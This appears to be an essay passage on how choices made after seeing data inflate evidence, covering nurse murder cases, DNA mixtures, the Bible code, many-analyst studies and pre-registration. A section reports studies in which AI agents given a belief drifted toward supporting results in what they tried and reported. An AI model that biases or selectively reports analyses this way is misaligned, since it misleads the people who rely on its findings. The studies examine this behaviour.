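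Meester and colleagues also question the factor of 27. If someone in a particular street wins the lottery, one can calculate the chance of a winner in that street, city or province, and the data give no basis for choosing among them. Similarly, Elffers corrected for the nurses on one ward but could as easily have corrected for all the nurses in the hospital or the country. Because the hypothesis came from the children's hospital's figures, Meester and colleagues prefer to test it on the Red Cross wards alone, which gives p = 0.022. This avoids using the same data to form and test the hypothesis, but de Berk was already a suspect when investigators gathered the Red Cross figures.

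Data from the same wards give a likelihood ratio of 91 if the normal rate of incidents comes from the other nurses' shifts, and 25 if it comes from all nurses' shifts, including de Berk's. Both figures are on the high side because they assume that a guilty de Berk would have had exactly her actual rate of incidents. That rate was chosen after the incidents were known, just as the clerk filled in Helen's column after opening the suitcase.

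Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong challenge a different assumption, that all innocent nurses have the same rate of incidents. Some nurses call a doctor sooner than others, and some get harder shifts. A nurse with de Berk's 201 shifts would have had 3.13 incidents on average, and de Berk had 14. If nurses' individual rates follow an exponential distribution, the chance of 14 or more is (3.13/4.13)¹⁴, or 1 in 49. They call this variation modest, though it means that for two nurses picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least double the other's rate. They knew of no research on how much nurses really differ. The 1 in 49 is best read as showing how much the result depended on assuming equal rates, which nobody had checked.

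| Calculation | Probability of so many incidents by chance |
|---|---|
| Elffers, nine incidents at the children's hospital | 1 in 6 billion |
| Elffers, incidents in the charges only | 1 in 342 million |
| Elffers, deaths only at the children's hospital | 1 in 2 million |
| Fisher's method, incidents in the charges only | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Fisher's method, corrected counts | 1 in 800 |
| Gill and colleagues, nurses' rates differ | 1 in 49 |
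| Meester and colleagues, Red Cross wards only | 1 in 45 |

A Bayesian analysis did not settle the matter either. The econometrician Aart de Vos started from prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and used likelihood ratios of 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about a "compulsion" and 1/2 for her never having confessed. This gave posterior odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90% probability of guilt. He offered this as a reason not to convict, and Meester and colleagues objected that he had made up the numbers. The result depends heavily on them, since the probability falls to 15% if the toxicology is left out, and to 10% if it is kept but the Red Cross ratio of 91 replaces the 7,000.

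### The verdicts

A court convicted de Berk in 2003 and sentenced her to life imprisonment. In 2004 the appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders, and wrote that "a statistical calculation of probability plays no part at all" in its verdict. That was true only of formal calculations. The judges considered a small number of cases proved by medical evidence, and treated the others as proved largely because they thought so many incidents during one nurse's shifts could not be a coincidence. Much of the verdict therefore still depended on the list of incidents, but it contained no calculation that a statistician could challenge.

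The toxicological evidence was later discredited, and the judges acquitted de Berk at a retrial in 2010. They praised her and the other nurses for trying to save patients whose lives had been shortened by medical errors.

### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) is guidance from Britain's Royal Statistical Society on investigating suspected killings by healthcare staff. It identifies three judgements that can change once there is a known suspect: which deaths are suspicious, which of these the suspect had the opportunity to cause, and which periods make a fair comparison. Even an honest pathologist who is unsure about a death may report it if a suspected killer was on duty, for fear of missing a victim, but not if another nurse was there, for fear of accusing someone innocent.

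Suppose 100 patients die on a ward, and a nurse who works a fifth of the shifts is present at 20 of the deaths. Reviewers who know the rota call 60% of the deaths in her shifts suspicious and 20% of the rest. That makes 28 suspicious deaths, 12 of them in her shifts, and the chance of 12 or more by luck is about 1 in 200. Yet patients died no more often when she was there. Reviewers who did not know the rota might have picked out as many deaths, but only about a fifth would have been in her shifts.

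Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which forensic pathologists evaluated the same autopsy findings about a child. They were more likely to conclude that the death was a homicide if told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Some commentators defended the pathologists, arguing that the carer's identity is relevant. It may be relevant to a court, but if the pathologist has already used it, the court will count it twice.

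Telling people about these biases does not prevent them, so Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding information such as the rota from those who classify the deaths. They also advise investigators to seek medical guidance from outside the hospital, because its managers may prefer a single culprit to questions about staffing. They still see some value in clusters. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman first noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying, but independent evidence, including altered wills and falsified medical records, made the case against him overwhelming.

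### The shift chart in the Letby case

English juries convicted Lucy Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and 2016. At her first trial, the prosecution showed the jury a chart of the nurses on duty at each incident in the case, on which Letby was the only nurse present every time. Critics object that the chart left out deaths and collapses that did not lead to charges, and that knowledge of the rota may have influenced which incidents led to charges.

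The prosecution argued that medical evidence showed deliberate harm and that the chart only showed who had had the opportunity. It did not give the jury a probability of coincidence, and it also relied on other evidence, including blood tests and notes in Letby's handwriting. Her presence at all the incidents on the chart is powerful evidence if the experts chose them without knowing who was on duty, but if they knew, the chart partly reflects their suspicion.

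In its *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case*, the Royal Statistical Society acknowledged its members' concerns but took no position on the verdicts. Letby maintains her innocence. Judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, according to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*, a report on the public inquiry into the hospital. The inquiry published its findings in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*, it examined how she had been able to commit the crimes, and its chair described a "complete failure" to protect the babies.

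The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send convictions back to the appeal court, is reviewing the case. In July 2026 it directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation. Officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. In November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review over alleged failures to disclose concerns about a prosecution expert, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026). Neither development concerns the chart, and the convictions still stood in early December 2026.

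### DNA mixtures

William Thompson, a criminologist who co-wrote the 2022 guidance, had earlier described a similar problem in DNA laboratories. Forensic scientists compare DNA at markers, which are places in the genome where people differ. Many crime-scene samples contain DNA from several people, and the DNA is often scarce or degraded. In such samples a contributor's variant may fail to show up, which analysts call drop-out, or a stray one may appear, so laboratories cannot require a perfect match.

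Bias enters DNA matching when an examiner decides which markers to trust after seeing the suspect's profile. The examiner accepts the signal at markers where the suspect fits, but where he doesn't, the examiner suspects that an allele went undetected (drop-out), calls the marker inconclusive and leaves it out of the match statistic. In 2009 Thompson compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole.

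Suppose a laboratory tests ten independent markers, and at each of them 30% of people would fit the mixture. The suspect fits at eight. These are some of the ways to treat the other two:

| Treatment of the two markers that do not fit | Result |
|---|---|
| Any misfit rules the suspect out | Excluded |
| Drop both and calculate from the other eight | 1 person in 15,000 would fit |
| Count everyone who would fit at eight or more of the ten | 1 person in 630 would fit |
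| Allow a 10% chance that a true contributor misfits at any marker | Likelihood ratio of 134 |

The examiner reports the second row, and 0.3⁸ is indeed about 1 in 15,000. But an examiner willing to excuse any two misfits would have included one innocent person in 630, about 24 times as many. The last row keeps all ten markers. Each fit has a ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, and each misfit 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, so the combined ratio is 3⁸/7². Dropping the misfits gives each of them a ratio of 1, like the shirt and the toy in the suitcase, and raises the combined ratio to 3⁸, or about 6,600. The examiner's 15,000 is even higher because the examiner assumes that a true contributor was certain to fit at the other eight markers.

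Examiners can fairly reply that drop-out is real and that excluding everyone with a misfit would clear many guilty people. Leaving out a marker is not wrong in itself either. If the examiner had rejected the same two markers because their signals were weak, before seeing any suspect's profile, the figure of 1 in 15,000 would be correct. The biologist Dan Krane, Thompson and others proposed a rule requiring this order in 2008. In his slides, *Interpretation errors in DNA profiling*, Krane says analysts should reach their conclusions about the evidence sample and write them down before looking at the reference profiles, which he calls "a controversial idea".

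One objection is that an examiner who knows too little about a case may ask the wrong question about the sample. Thompson takes this seriously, but argues that laboratories can deal with contextual bias rigorously without withholding all case information from scientists. The order in which they learn things is what matters. The examiner needs to know where the sample came from, but not which variants the suspect has.

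Software has changed the calculation more than the rule has. Probabilistic genotyping programs assign probabilities to drop-out and stray signals, as in the last row of the table, so a misfit lowers the likelihood ratio instead of being left out of it. An article in The Champion (2018) attributes the closure of crime laboratories in Austin and Washington in large part to failures in interpreting mixtures. The article is hosted by a company that sells such software and so has an interest in that conclusion. The programs still leave some choices to the analyst, who usually has to enter the number of people who contributed to the sample. An analyst who tries two and then three can compare the ratios before choosing the more convenient number.

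### The Bible code

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published an article in *Statistical Science* about hidden words in the Hebrew text of Genesis. They looked for words whose letters lie at equal distances, such as every tenth letter. The names of famous rabbis seemed to lie unusually close to the rabbis' dates of birth or death, although the rabbis lived long after Genesis was written. The Skeptic's *Are there hidden messages in the Bible?* gives the significance level as 0.00002 and reports that a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* showed no such pattern. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics, which publishes the journal, later explained that the editors had presented the article as a "challenging puzzle", without meaning to endorse it.

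The list of names was the weak point. A medieval rabbi may have a personal name, a title, an acronym and the name of a famous book, each with more than one acceptable spelling. Suppose each of 32 rabbis gets a score between 0 and 1 for the distance between name and date. If there is no code, all scores are equally likely, so the average should be about 0.5. If each rabbi has two acceptable spellings with unrelated scores, and someone always keeps the closer one, the average falls to about 0.33. A reader who believes the spellings were fixed in advance will calculate a probability of about 1 in 2,000 for an average that low. With three spellings, the average is about 0.25 and the probability is below 1 in 5 million. The published figure, 1 in 50,000, lies between the two.

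In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues argued that the Bible code result merely reflected choices made in designing the experiment and collecting its data. To show how much freedom those choices allowed, they drew up their own list of names, using variations of the same kind. They found the same "code" in the Hebrew *War and Peace*, as Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay describe in *The Torah Codes*.

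This demonstration proves that choosing names can produce such a result, but not that Witztum and his colleagues produced theirs that way. To look for evidence that they did, the critics changed the original choices one at a time. If nobody has tuned a list, small and equally acceptable changes should improve the result about as often as they weaken it. Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg, in *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations*, applied this test to a second experiment by the same team, which used the names of nations, and the changes almost always made the result worse. A real code could also explain this if the new spellings were less correct than the originals, but not if they were equally good.

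Witztum and his colleagues replied that Shlomo Havlin, a scholar at Bar-Ilan University, had drawn up the list of names independently, and that the critics' list for *War and Peace* broke the rules he had followed. This would be a good defence if Havlin had worked without any knowledge of the results or any contact that could have influenced him, because the spellings could not then have been chosen to fit the scores. The two sides never agreed on whether he had. McKay and colleagues also ran many new experiments, which did not depend on settling that question, and detected the code in none of them.

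## How much do analysts differ on the same evidence?

The two sides in the Bible code dispute never agreed on what each person had known when the names were chosen. Studies with many analysts avoid that question by giving the same data and claim to people who work separately and usually have no stake in the answer, then comparing their results. In the broadest of these studies, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies.

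### One hundred published studies

Earlier projects had mostly examined a single question each, so a critic could say that the organisers had picked one on which analysts were bound to disagree. Aczel and colleagues instead drew their studies from a stratified random sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. From each study they took one claim backed by a statistically significant result. At least five analysts received the claim, the data and the original article. Each could run any number of analyses but had to reach a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. Each then produced one statistic to compare with the original. If the article reported several versions of its result, the organisers specified details such as exclusions so that the comparison was with the right one.

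Other volunteers checked whether researchers would accept the analyses as reasonable and whether the conclusions followed from the results. They worked from written descriptions and did not check the code, so they were more likely to catch an unsuitable method than a programming error.

How well the reanalyses agreed with the originals depends on the measure:

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
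| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Studies in which every reanalyst reached the original conclusion | 34% |
| Studies in which more than half of them did | 80% |

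A tolerance of 0.05 standard deviations is strict, because chance alone gives the effect size a standard error of about 0.14 in a study that compares two groups of 100 people. Agreement on conclusions is therefore more informative than agreement on effect sizes. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five analysts would agree with it in about 22% of studies. They did so in 34%, so disagreement was probably concentrated in some of the studies.

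Agreement differed most clearly between experiments and observational studies. Aczel and colleagues found that reanalyses reached the original conclusion 82% of the time for experiments and 69% for observational studies. Their effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original 44% of the time for experiments and 28% for observational studies. The difference is plausible because experiments usually have fewer variables and leave the analyst less to adjust for. Agreement did not increase with sample size and differed little between the main disciplines.

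Analysts who rated themselves as more expert agreed with the original study about as often as the others. The reanalysis relied on these self-ratings, most of which were near the top of the scale, so Goethe University Frankfurt's press release *Conclusions Often Diverge When Hundreds of Researchers Reanalyze the Same Data* (2026) goes too far in stating that the discrepancies "were not due to a lack of expertise".

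The sample probably leans towards sound studies, because Aczel and colleagues left out those whose data they could not obtain or whose published result they could not reproduce. The analysts had seen the original article, which may have led them to use similar methods, although some may have wanted to find something new.

### Earlier projects

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) made this kind of study well known with *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, which tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave teams the same brain scans in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. Breznau and colleagues (2022) used survey data on immigration and the welfare state in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*.

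| Project | Teams | Question | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 | Do darker-skinned players get more red cards? | Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93; 20 teams found a significant bias |
| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 | Nine hypotheses about brain activity during gambling decisions | For five hypotheses, 21% to 37% of teams reported a significant effect |
| Breznau and colleagues | 73 | Does immigration reduce support for the welfare state? | About 25% of estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and 58% neither |

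These projects let every choice vary at once. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) removed some of the choices in stages. They asked 146 teams to estimate how a US programme that lets some immigrants work legally had affected employment. The teams did this first with few constraints, then with a prescribed research design, and finally with that design and data that the organisers had cleaned. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The spread narrowed only when teams received the cleaned data. Prescribing the design had not narrowed it, largely because teams didn't follow the design exactly. Analysts drop cases and decide who belongs in which category during cleaning, so these choices seem to account for a good part of the disagreement.

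Other choices can matter very little. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which 16 teams studied whether people who have never married have more heart attacks and strokes than people who live with a partner. The teams adjusted for different variables, such as age or smoking. When the organisers ran the same type of analysis with each team's set of adjustments, the relative risks ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16.

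### Errors and different questions

*Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2021) argues that the red-card project exaggerates how much equally good analyses differ, because its research question was unclear and the teams answered different questions. One team might ask whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall, and another whether they get more than lighter-skinned players in the same position. The answers could differ and both be right. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with a precisely defined question, the results varied only within a narrow range.

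Some of the spread also comes from mistakes. Bartoš and colleagues note that several of the teams ignored the fact that the same players and referees appear many times in the data. Treating such records as independent usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

Specifying the quantity to estimate does not always make analysts agree, but a detailed analysis plan can remove much of the spread. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested this with AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code. In nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, they told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, and a separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. The remaining analyses still disagreed, in one dataset even about the direction of the effect. But when the agents received one human team's full specification for the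 red-card data, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

Auspurg and Brüderl are probably right that much of the red-card spread came from a vague research question. This is less reassuring about post hoc choice, because published claims are often just as vague. An author who can choose which version of the question to answer after seeing the data has the same freedom as one who can choose among methods.

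### Pooling many analyses of one dataset

Bartoš and colleagues propose a way to combine the results of such projects. An ordinary meta-analysis, which pools separate studies, assumes that each estimate comes from new data. If each of K teams has a standard error of s, and their analyses differ by a standard deviation of τ, the two methods give these standard errors for the average:

ordinary meta-analysis: √((s² + τ²)/K)

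single-dataset meta-analysis: √(s² + τ²/K)

With s = 0.15, τ = 0.10 and 100 teams, the first formula gives 0.018 and the second 0.150. With the first formula, an organiser could make the uncertainty arbitrarily small by recruiting more teams, without collecting more data. Bartoš and colleagues prevent this by giving each team's likelihood a weight of 1/K, so that all the analyses together count as one analysis of the data.

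For the red-card data, Bartoš and colleagues' pooled odds ratio is 1.24, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.39. This supports Silberzahn and colleagues' view that the results leaned towards a bias against darker-skinned players. But the interval applies to the average analysis. Bartoš and colleagues estimate the spread between teams at 0.13 on the logarithmic scale, so even without sampling error, 95% of analyses would give odds ratios from about 0.96 to 1.60.

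The correction matters more in the marriage study. In a conventional Bayesian meta-analysis, the data are about 120,000 times more probable if marital status is linked to heart disease and stroke than if it is not. In the corrected version, they are 7 times more probable if there is no link. The corrected figure also depends on a very wide prior, under which a sevenfold difference in risk would be unremarkable. Reducing the prior's standard deviation from 2 to 0.2 on the logarithmic scale would bring the Bayes factor to about 0.9, which favours neither side.

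Pooling makes sense only if the teams are estimating the same quantity, as Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't resolve Auspurg and Brüderl's objection. It also assumes that the submitted analyses are a fair sample of the plausible ones, so it can't correct a bias that most of the teams share.

### Six calculations about the origin of COVID-19

Bayesian analysts who agree on most of the facts can still differ by far more than these teams did. Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, which publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed events. In a $100,000 debate that ended in early 2024, he argued that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and Peter Miller argued that it came from animals. Both judges decided in Miller's favor.

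Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), a long account of the debate, compares calculations by six people: the two debaters, the two judges, Alexander and another observer. Their final odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude, or about seven without Miller's figure, which was the most extreme and which Alexander did not take entirely seriously. The four who were not debaters differed by a factor of about 50, which is enough to turn odds of 7 to 1 for a hypothesis into 7 to 1 against it.

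Nobody disputed that Wuhan has an institute that studies bat coronaviruses, or that many of the first known patients had links to the city's Huanan seafood market. The difficulty is choosing what to compare these facts with. One analyst might base the prior odds on past epidemics of new viruses, most of which came from animals. Another might use outbreaks that began near a laboratory working on related viruses, a class with very few members.

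The likelihood ratios also depend on the choice of reference class. If the virus came from animals, the probability of an outbreak in Wuhan depends on which places the analyst counts. The city has about 1% of China's urban population, but its share is larger if the analyst counts only big transport hubs with a wildlife trade. If the virus came from a laboratory, the probability of an early cluster at the Huanan market is tiny if every place where residents meet is equally likely. It is much higher if the analyst counts only crowded places where doctors would notice an outbreak. Each of these choices can change the odds by a factor of ten or more, and the factors multiply.

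Dependence between findings can have an even larger effect. Suppose two findings are certain if a hypothesis is true, and each has a probability of 0.01 if it is false. If they are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 10,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that something else would have produced both findings anyway. The probability of seeing both if the hypothesis is false is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01², or just over 0.1, and the ratio falls to about 10, roughly a thousandth of what an analyst who ignored that 10% chance would calculate.

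Both sides of the dispute over COVID-19's origin rely on pieces of evidence that may not be independent of each other. The early cases and the virus samples that point to the market both depend partly on where investigators looked. Several features of the virus's genome that seem to point to a laboratory might share a single natural explanation. All six people assigned their numbers after the main facts were known, so, like Feuerverger, they could not show that they would have chosen the same categories beforehand.

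### AI agents with opposite beliefs

Human analysts with different beliefs also differ in other ways, which makes the effect of a belief hard to isolate. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, varied only the belief. They gave AI agents the immigration data and a short statement that immigration either strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. The average gap between the two groups' reported effects was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposite views on immigration. A gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection. The groups' results were almost the same in the first round, then moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose what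 to report. The definition of immigration mattered most. Counting immigrants already in a country cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while counting new arrivals raised them about fivefold. Agents told that immigration strengthens support were more likely to count new arrivals. Across this and three other topics, 86% of the reports passed an AI review, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

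Bertran and colleagues found that describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, while telling agents to look for supporting analyses had a much larger one. The amount of searching may explain why the two studies differ, since Miao and colleagues' agents had 100 results to choose from and showed almost no gap at the start. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that AI analyses can differ even between runs with identical settings, so some variation does not depend on belief.

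### How much of this freedom do analysts use?

Studies with many analysts measure how much freedom analysts have in their choices, but not how often researchers use that freedom to reach an answer they prefer, because most of the volunteers have little to gain from any particular result. An author who needs a publishable finding might use it far more than the volunteers do, and one who settled on a method beforehand might not use it at all.

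Some indirect evidence comes from Aczel and colleagues' project, where the median effect size was 0.43 in the original studies and 0.35 in the reanalyses. They suggest that the original authors may have leaned towards larger effects, the reanalysts towards smaller ones, or both. A less troubling explanation is that the project included only claims with significant results. Selecting for significance favours studies whose authors happened to choose an analysis that gave a large effect, even if they chose it without first looking at the results.

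The gap between human teams with opposite views on immigration is also ambiguous. Someone who expects immigration to weaken the welfare state may have sincerely thought, before seeing any data, that the total number of immigrants was the right measure. The final reports don't show whether the belief influenced the choice of measure or the choice of which result to publish.

Miao and colleagues tried to detect selective reporting by comparing 897 human estimates with thousands of analyses by AI agents. If the human estimates were typical of the agents' results, about 5% would fall in the most extreme 5% of those results, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents' analyses used, and a harmless habit that the agents don't share with people could also produce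 unusual results. When they repeated the comparison with another company's AI model, 93% of the human estimates were classified the same way. A quirk of one model is therefore an unlikely explanation, but both models could still differ from human researchers in the same way.

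## Does pre-registration work?

Miao and colleagues had to look for signs of selective reporting in the published estimates. If the original researchers had recorded their planned analyses before seeing any data, anyone could have compared the plans with the papers, which is the purpose of pre-registration. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, quotes a definition by the psychologist Daniel Lakens and colleagues, who require a complete description of the planned analyses, "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analysed". A note in the clerk's drawer would not meet this standard, because the clerk could have written it after opening the suitcase. Researchers therefore deposit their plans on public websites that date each document and prevent later changes.

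### What should a registration contain?

A registration for a Bayesian assessment has to fix every choice that could move the posterior odds. Before opening the case that may be Helen's, the clerk could register this plan:

| Entry | Plan | Choice it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Four items, taken out without looking; nobody has opened the case yet | Taking out a fifth item if the first four disappoint |
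| Reference class and prior | The 11 unlabelled cases in this office, all equally likely to be Helen's, so prior odds of 1 to 10 | Switching to a larger or smaller group of cases |
| Relevant categories | Climbing gear (0.4 for Helen, 0.1 for strangers), other sports kit (0.3, 0.2), office clothes (0.2, 0.3), children's things (0.1, 0.4); Helen's figures come from her past trips, the strangers' from a luggage survey | Splitting off chalk bags, or fitting Helen's figures to the contents |
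| "Other" category | None; every item keeps the likelihood ratio of its category | Calling the shirt and the toy irrelevant |
| Disqualifying findings | None in these four categories | Deciding that a toy rules Helen out |
| Exclusions | Only things that station staff put in the case, such as a storage tag | Leaving out an awkward item as a stray |
| Unforeseen items | If an item fits two categories, calculate the odds both ways and report both | Picking the more convenient category |
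| Report | All four items and the posterior odds, whatever they are | Keeping quiet about a poor match |

Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, and a colleague can check this before the case is opened. This check is useful because registration does not correct wrong likelihoods, such as those of the neutral rule.

The entry for unforeseen items is easy to forget. Suppose the harness in the original example turns out to be a child's size. Its likelihood ratio is 4 if it is classed as climbing gear and 1/4 if it is classed as a child's item. Choosing the second category instead of the first cuts the probability that the case is Helen's from 21% to 1.6%, and a clerk without a rule would have to choose knowing both results.

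### Registry entries, detailed plans and Registered Reports

Few registrations are this specific. The American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials requires only some basic entries. Researchers can attach a pre-analysis plan, which details the hypotheses they will test and how, but only about half do, and nobody vets the plans. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, point out that psychologists take a registration to include such a plan, while in economics it often doesn't.

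They also found many vague entries. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" instead of the incidence of cardiac arrest can still decide afterwards which aspect of health to report. A similarly vague entry for the Talpiot tomb, such as "whether the names fit the family of Jesus", would have left open all three choices that Feuerverger's result depended on.

For a Registered Report, reviewers assess the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first journal to accept Registered Reports, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a forerunner that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran from 1976 to 1992.

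The journal's agreement to publish matters because registering a plan does not stop researchers from withholding results. The historian who searched ten archives could have registered every search and still published only the one that found something. A journal that had accepted the study in advance would also have published the nine searches that found nothing.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

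Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure for judging a treatment, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

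Registration would cause such a fall if earlier researchers had chosen their main outcome after seeing the results. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to report those measures as primary outcomes, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, which is close to the rate before 2000.

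But every registered trial in this comparison is also recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin tested some alternative explanations and found, for example, that researchers used placebos for comparison about as often in both periods. However, better routine care may have left less room for new treatments to improve outcomes, and Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show cause and effect.

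The kind of outcome measured also changed. Of the listed trials, 16 of the earlier ones measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. This change does not account for the fall in successes, because successes also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events.

Twelve of the later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers must have registered partway through. Late registration still limits the choice of outcome if the researchers have not yet seen the results, but the dates in the list do not show whether they had.

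Other medical comparisons have had mixed results. Wiseman and Watt cite one that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, and another in which unregistered trials showed larger effects. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in the number of p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. Fang and Humphreys's test could miss researchers who switched to an outcome with a very low p-value, which is one way the earlier heart trials could have succeeded so often.

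### Does outside review make the difference?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. The 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists test, because even if every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only 90% would succeed.

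The 44% is harder to interpret. Researchers may prefer Registered Reports for risky ideas because the journal will publish the study even if the idea fails, and risky ideas fail more often in any format. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a fixed plan from the effect of guaranteed publication.

*Preregistration in practice* (2024), by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, examined registration without that guarantee and had a very different result. It compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for registration with 193 related unregistered studies. About 68% of the findings were positive in each group. But the registered studies typically had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect and could have hidden a fall in false positives. For example, if half of all tested hypotheses are true, raising the chance of detecting a real effect from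 60% to 80% adds 10 percentage points to the share of positive results.

Wiseman and Watt suspect that ordinary registries involve too little scrutiny. They studied a registry at the University of Edinburgh for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask for revisions to almost all of them, and do not let researchers change or withdraw a plan once testing has started. Wiseman and Watt compared 100 registered hypotheses with 204 unregistered ones from the same journals. They also summarise earlier work, including comparisons by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues that combined Registered Reports with other registrations:

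| Comparison | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues, psychology | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | Registry, usually with little scrutiny | About 68% | About 68% |
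| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Registry with review | 16% | 47% |
| *European Journal of Parapsychology*, 1976 to 1992 | Forerunner of Registered Reports | 8% | 28% |

These figures fit the idea that review matters, but none of the comparisons used random assignment to registration. Researchers who volunteer for a strict registry may also run more careful experiments. Watt helped found the Edinburgh registry, and all the analyses in the 2026 study were exploratory.

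Parapsychology has one advantage as a test case: if psychic abilities do not exist, chance should support no more than about 5% of hypotheses at the usual threshold. The unregistered studies reported about nine times that rate and the registered ones about three times. If the two groups were otherwise alike, registration removed most of the excess. The rest could come from flaws that a plan does not prevent, such as poor randomisation, or from missing results, since only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies on the registry had posted any.

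### Trials in economics with and without a detailed plan

Brodeur and colleagues separated the effect of a registry entry from that of a detailed plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials published in 15 economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these studies, 83 had been registered before the trial ended, 44 of them with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues then counted the results just on either side of the significance threshold. If many more are just significant than just short of it, either researchers have pushed results past the threshold or journals have rejected results that narrowly missed it.

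Registration alone made no detectable difference to this count. Among the registered trials, however, the share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how many times more likely a significant result was to reach publication than a non-significant one:

| Trials | Significant results compared with non-significant ones |
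|---|---|
| Unregistered | 1.67 times as likely |
| Registered, all | 1.65 times |
| Registered without a plan | 2.09 times |
| Registered with a plan | 1.38 times |

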